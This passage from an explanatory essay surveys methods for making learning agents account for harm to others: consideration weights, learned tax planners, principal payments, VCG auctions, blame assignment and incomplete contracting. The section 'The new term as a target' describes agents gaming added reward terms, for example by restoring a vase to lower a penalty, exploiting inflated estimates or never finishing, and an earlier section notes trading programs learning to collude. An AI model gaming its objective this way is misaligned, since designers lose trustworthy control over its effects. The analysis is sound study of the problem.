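A high weight on another agent's reward can reduce the total reward across all agents. In another example, an agent's shortest path crosses someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points if the agent takes it. With a weight of 1 on the owner's reward, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps a third agent out, and the third agent has to take a longer path. The fence prevents a loss of 20 points, while the other two agents together lose more than 50. The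 agent builds it anyway because it counts the owner's loss as 200.

The designer also has to decide how to combine different people's interests. Alamdari and colleagues describe several agents who will each want to play with the same doll. An agent that maximises the average outcome leaves the doll close to most of them. One that considers the worst case moves it closer to whoever is furthest away. A third counts losses but not gains, and leaves the doll where it is because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

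Unlike an impact penalty, this method requires estimates of who will be affected, what they want and how well they could do in each state. Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting these from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not test them. People's rewards may also be on different scales, so the same number can represent a small annoyance for one person and a serious loss for another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a way to respect people with different values, which makes good estimates of those values even more important.

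The other agents in these experiments do not learn, so the method counts a direct effect, such as a missing key, but not what happens when others change their behaviour in response. In a market, those responses can cause most of the harm.

### Learned taxes

A tax can change behaviour without the agents having to care about one another. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a central program, the tax planner, to set taxes for other learning agents. It observes the whole state of the simulation and every agent's action. It then chooses a tax rate θᵢ for each agent and the share δᵢ of the revenue that the agent receives. If rᵢ is the agent's original reward, its new reward is

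rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ × Σθⱼrⱼ.

The planner's own reward is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, so it learns to set taxes that raise the total.

In one of their games, two agents are in a locked room. One can leave and earn 10 points, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Selfish learners fail because the agent that pulls the lever gains nothing for itself. If the planner taxes the agent that leaves at 50% and gives the revenue to the other, they end up with 5 and 4 points respectively, so both gain from cooperating. In the experiments, agents trained with the learned taxes reached the best possible total, while agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely.

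In a larger game, five agents earn points by picking apples. Apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water, but cleaning earns no points. With the tax planner, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two did both jobs, and two only picked. The pickers paid heavy taxes, and the cleaner received the most from the planner. The group earned more than groups trained with the three other methods Hua and colleagues tested in this game.

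They also offer a proof that a planner which maximises the total arrives at the equivalent of the ideal Pigovian tax. However, the proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another, a serious gap in a method meant for interacting agents. The first game also shows that raising the total is different from charging for harm, since the agent that leaves the room doesn't hurt the one it pays.

The planner can learn from the rewards which actions are harmful, so it doesn't need this information in advance. But it needs a list of everyone affected and an accurate record of their rewards and actions. If the waste also harmed a downstream village that was not in the game, the planner would not count that harm. The planner can also collect taxes at no cost from agents that cannot hide income or leave, whereas traders can move to another exchange.

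### Paying for the less harmful choice

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a case with two parties. An agent chooses how to act, and a principal, such as an insurer or a platform, bears some of the consequences and can offer the agent payments. In the simulation, the agent's only aim is to reach a goal quickly. A fast action causes a lot of pollution, a slow one causes less, and a detour reduces the pollution that has built up. The principal's losses depend on the pollution.

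The table uses invented payoffs for a single choice. The fifth column gives the smallest payment that would make each action as attractive to the agent as the fast one.

| Action | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | Total | Payment needed | Principal's payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | −10 | −4 | 0 | −10 |
| Slow | 4 | −5 | −1 | 2 | −7 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 |

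If the principal does not intervene, the agent chooses the fast action, which has the worst total. If the principal has to compensate the agent for whatever the agent gives up, the last column ranks the actions in the same order as the total, so a selfish principal will pay for the action with the best total.

The principal doesn't know the agent's payoffs at first, so Helou proposes a method with two phases. In the first phase, the principal finds the necessary payments by keeping each offer fixed for a batch of rounds and observing how often the agent takes it. If an offer of 3 for the detour fails and an offer of 5 works, the next offer is 4. In the second phase, the principal uses these estimates to learn which actions are worth paying for. Helou proves that the average loss compared with the best possible total shrinks towards zero over time.

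The simulation tests something simpler, a fixed subsidy for taking the detour, which Helou set in advance to cover the agent's cost. With the subsidy, the agent took more detours, pollution fell and the total payoff rose. This shows that a crude payment can help when somebody knows roughly how large it should be. The simulation does not test whether the principal could find the right amount.

The theorem also depends on two demanding assumptions. The agent must respond nearly as well as possible to the offers it receives, which excludes an agent that keeps refusing good offers to get better ones. The principal must also observe the agent many times in every state, but a regulator can't cause hundreds of market crashes to find out what payment would keep traders from selling. The total includes only the principal and the agent, so pollution that harms a third party would still go uncounted.

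### Pricing harm by auction

Those affected could also report their own losses. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for learning agents, which may use different algorithms and plan over different periods. They build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Everyone states how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays

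the most the others could have had without this participant − what the others actually get.

Suppose working at night is worth $100 to a workshop, and a quiet night is worth $40 and $30 to its two neighbours. Since $100 is more than the neighbours' total of $70, the mechanism allows night work and charges the workshop $70 for the quiet they lose. If night work were worth only $50 to the workshop and it exaggerated to get permission, it would pay $70 for something worth $50. When the others' reports are fixed, nobody can gain by lying.

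This removes the need for a planner who knows everybody's losses, but it creates other problems. The neighbours don't receive the $70, because payments that rose with their stated losses would encourage them to exaggerate. The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. If both neighbours claim that quiet is worth $101, quiet wins and neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have outweighed the workshop. The total value falls from $100 to $70. In simulations, simple trading programs have learned to coordinate without communicating, so a mechanism that is safe against one dishonest agent may be unsafe against several learning ones.

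The payment also leaves out harm to anyone who doesn't take part in the auction. A neighbour who has never heard of it, or doesn't yet know that night work will disturb her, cannot report a loss.

### Small impacts that add up

A thousand factories stand beside a lake that can absorb 600 kilograms of waste a day. Above that level the fish die, at a cost of $1 million a day. Each factory releases one kilogram a day and could avoid doing so for $300. Limiting each factory to one kilogram, a six-hundredth of what the lake can absorb, seems strict but does not save the fish, because the factories can all comply and still release 1,000 kilograms a day in total.

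A penalty based on comparing each factory's action with doing nothing misses the harm. If any one factory stopped, the other 999 would still kill the fish, so the penalty is zero for all thousand. A difference reward also deducts nothing for the harm.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies robots that cause little or no harm alone but cause harm together. The robots receive a joint penalty. A separate program then estimates each robot's contribution by considering how events could have gone differently, and divides the penalty accordingly.

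Dividing the $1 million equally among the lake's polluters would charge each factory $1,000, which is more than stopping would cost. Once 400 had stopped, the fish would survive and the charge would disappear. None of the 400 would have a reason to start again, because the harm would return and that factory's share would be about $1,660. The total cost would be $120,000 a day instead of $1 million. But if all thousand programs responded to the previous day's charge at the same time, they would all stop, the charge would disappear, and they would all start again.

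A cap on the total avoids both the blame and the oscillation. An authority could issue 600 permits and let the factories trade them. Ng and colleagues point out that a Pigovian tax requires an authority to know the price of the harm fairly accurately and to enforce payment. With permits, trading sets the price, but the authority still has to measure each factory's waste and know how much the lake can absorb. That may be possible for a lake, but the amount of selling a market can absorb shrinks in a crisis, so a cap chosen on a calm day could be far too high.

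### The new term as a target

An agent optimises any term that a designer adds to its reward. The agents that put the rescued vase back on the belt did so to reduce their penalty. Similarly, a stronger fairness penalty made a congestion controller share a link less equally.

A considerate agent could exploit errors in its estimates of other people's prospects. Suppose it can finish in one of two states that it likes equally. The first is worth 10 to other people, but the agent estimates 9. The second is worth 7, but the agent estimates 12. The agent chooses the second, which leaves others worse off but scores higher for consideration. The more states it can compare, the more likely it is to find one with a badly inflated estimate.

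An agent can also gain by never finishing if it expects a negative reward for other people's prospects, because that reward arrives when it finishes. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty, future rewards count fully and the agent is always able to finish. Many real programs, including those that trade, run indefinitely and have no natural final state.

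### Late, thinly spread and unknown effects

Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, so a late effect may hardly count even if the reward includes it. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, a harm of 100 that arrives after 1,000 steps counts as about 1.8 when the agent chooses its action. Raising γ makes late harms count more but slows learning, because more events separate an action from the results that count.

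An effect may also be too small to detect in any one case. If an action lowers the total by 0.01 and other events move the total up or down by about 1, a learner needs roughly 10,000 trials before the random error is as small as the effect, and by then the other agents may have changed their behaviour. Auctions among people also miss small effects, because nobody will submit a bid to save a cent, even though an action that costs a million people one cent each does $10,000 of damage.

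Some effects are missing from the reward because the designer never thought of them. Random auxiliary goals offer partial protection, since they can make an agent cautious about effects that nobody listed. But these goals can depend only on things that the agent's model represents. If a routing program's model includes packets and delays but not electricity, random goals built from that model can't account for power use.

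Nokhiz and colleagues distinguish three reasons for harmful omissions: ignorance, error and the choice to put short-term goals first. Better measurement can help with the first two but does little about the third. A trading firm that knows its program destabilises the market may still prefer the profit, and somebody else has to change the firm's incentives before it will change the program's reward.

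### Can any reward be complete?

These difficulties support the view that designers should stop expecting a reward to include everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to an employment contract. Contracts between people are usually, perhaps always, incomplete because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation.

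People manage with incomplete contracts because other institutions fill the gaps. A removal worker paid by the box will normally walk round a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the customer would be angry, the employer might deduct the cost and a court would probably agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI that can connect an incomplete reward to this outside structure, as people do.

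On this view, a list of penalties will always have gaps, so the designer should put more effort into norms, revision and enforceable rules. Outside rules can also work without measuring how much each agent contributed to the harm. For example, a trading halt stops every program at once, regardless of which one caused the fall in prices.

The comparison with workers is weakest where norms are missing. People have long agreed that breaking a customer's vase is wrong, but they have no comparable norm for how much of a link's capacity a congestion controller should take from an older protocol. Norms also differ between communities. For example, the two language models that blocked the road together had been trained on different rules for emergency vehicles.

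Revising the reward depends on noticing the harm in time. The theorem on revising a proxy guarantees improvement only if the optimiser changes the world slowly and a person knows how much each omitted attribute matters. Even prompt revision can't reverse some harms, such as the extinction of a fish species or the bankruptcy of a firm.

Rules have the same weakness as rewards if firms train programs to satisfy them. A rule has to define a violation, and a program can learn to behave in ways that fall just outside the definition. Courts can sometimes judge conduct by a rule's purpose instead, but only months or years after the fact.

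Adding indirect effects to a reward can help even if rewards are always incomplete. A toll can cut delay without accounting for noise or fumes, and the agent in the factory gridworld returned the key with only a small weight on the other agent's reward. Outside rules are most necessary for effects that the designer can't measure or can't attribute to one agent. Nokhiz and colleagues propose a similar division, with direct effects in the objective, taxes and constraints in a regulatory layer above it, and further layers for monitoring and long-term planning. Their position paper has no experiments, and the higher layers depend on people noticing feedback loops that the lower layers miss.
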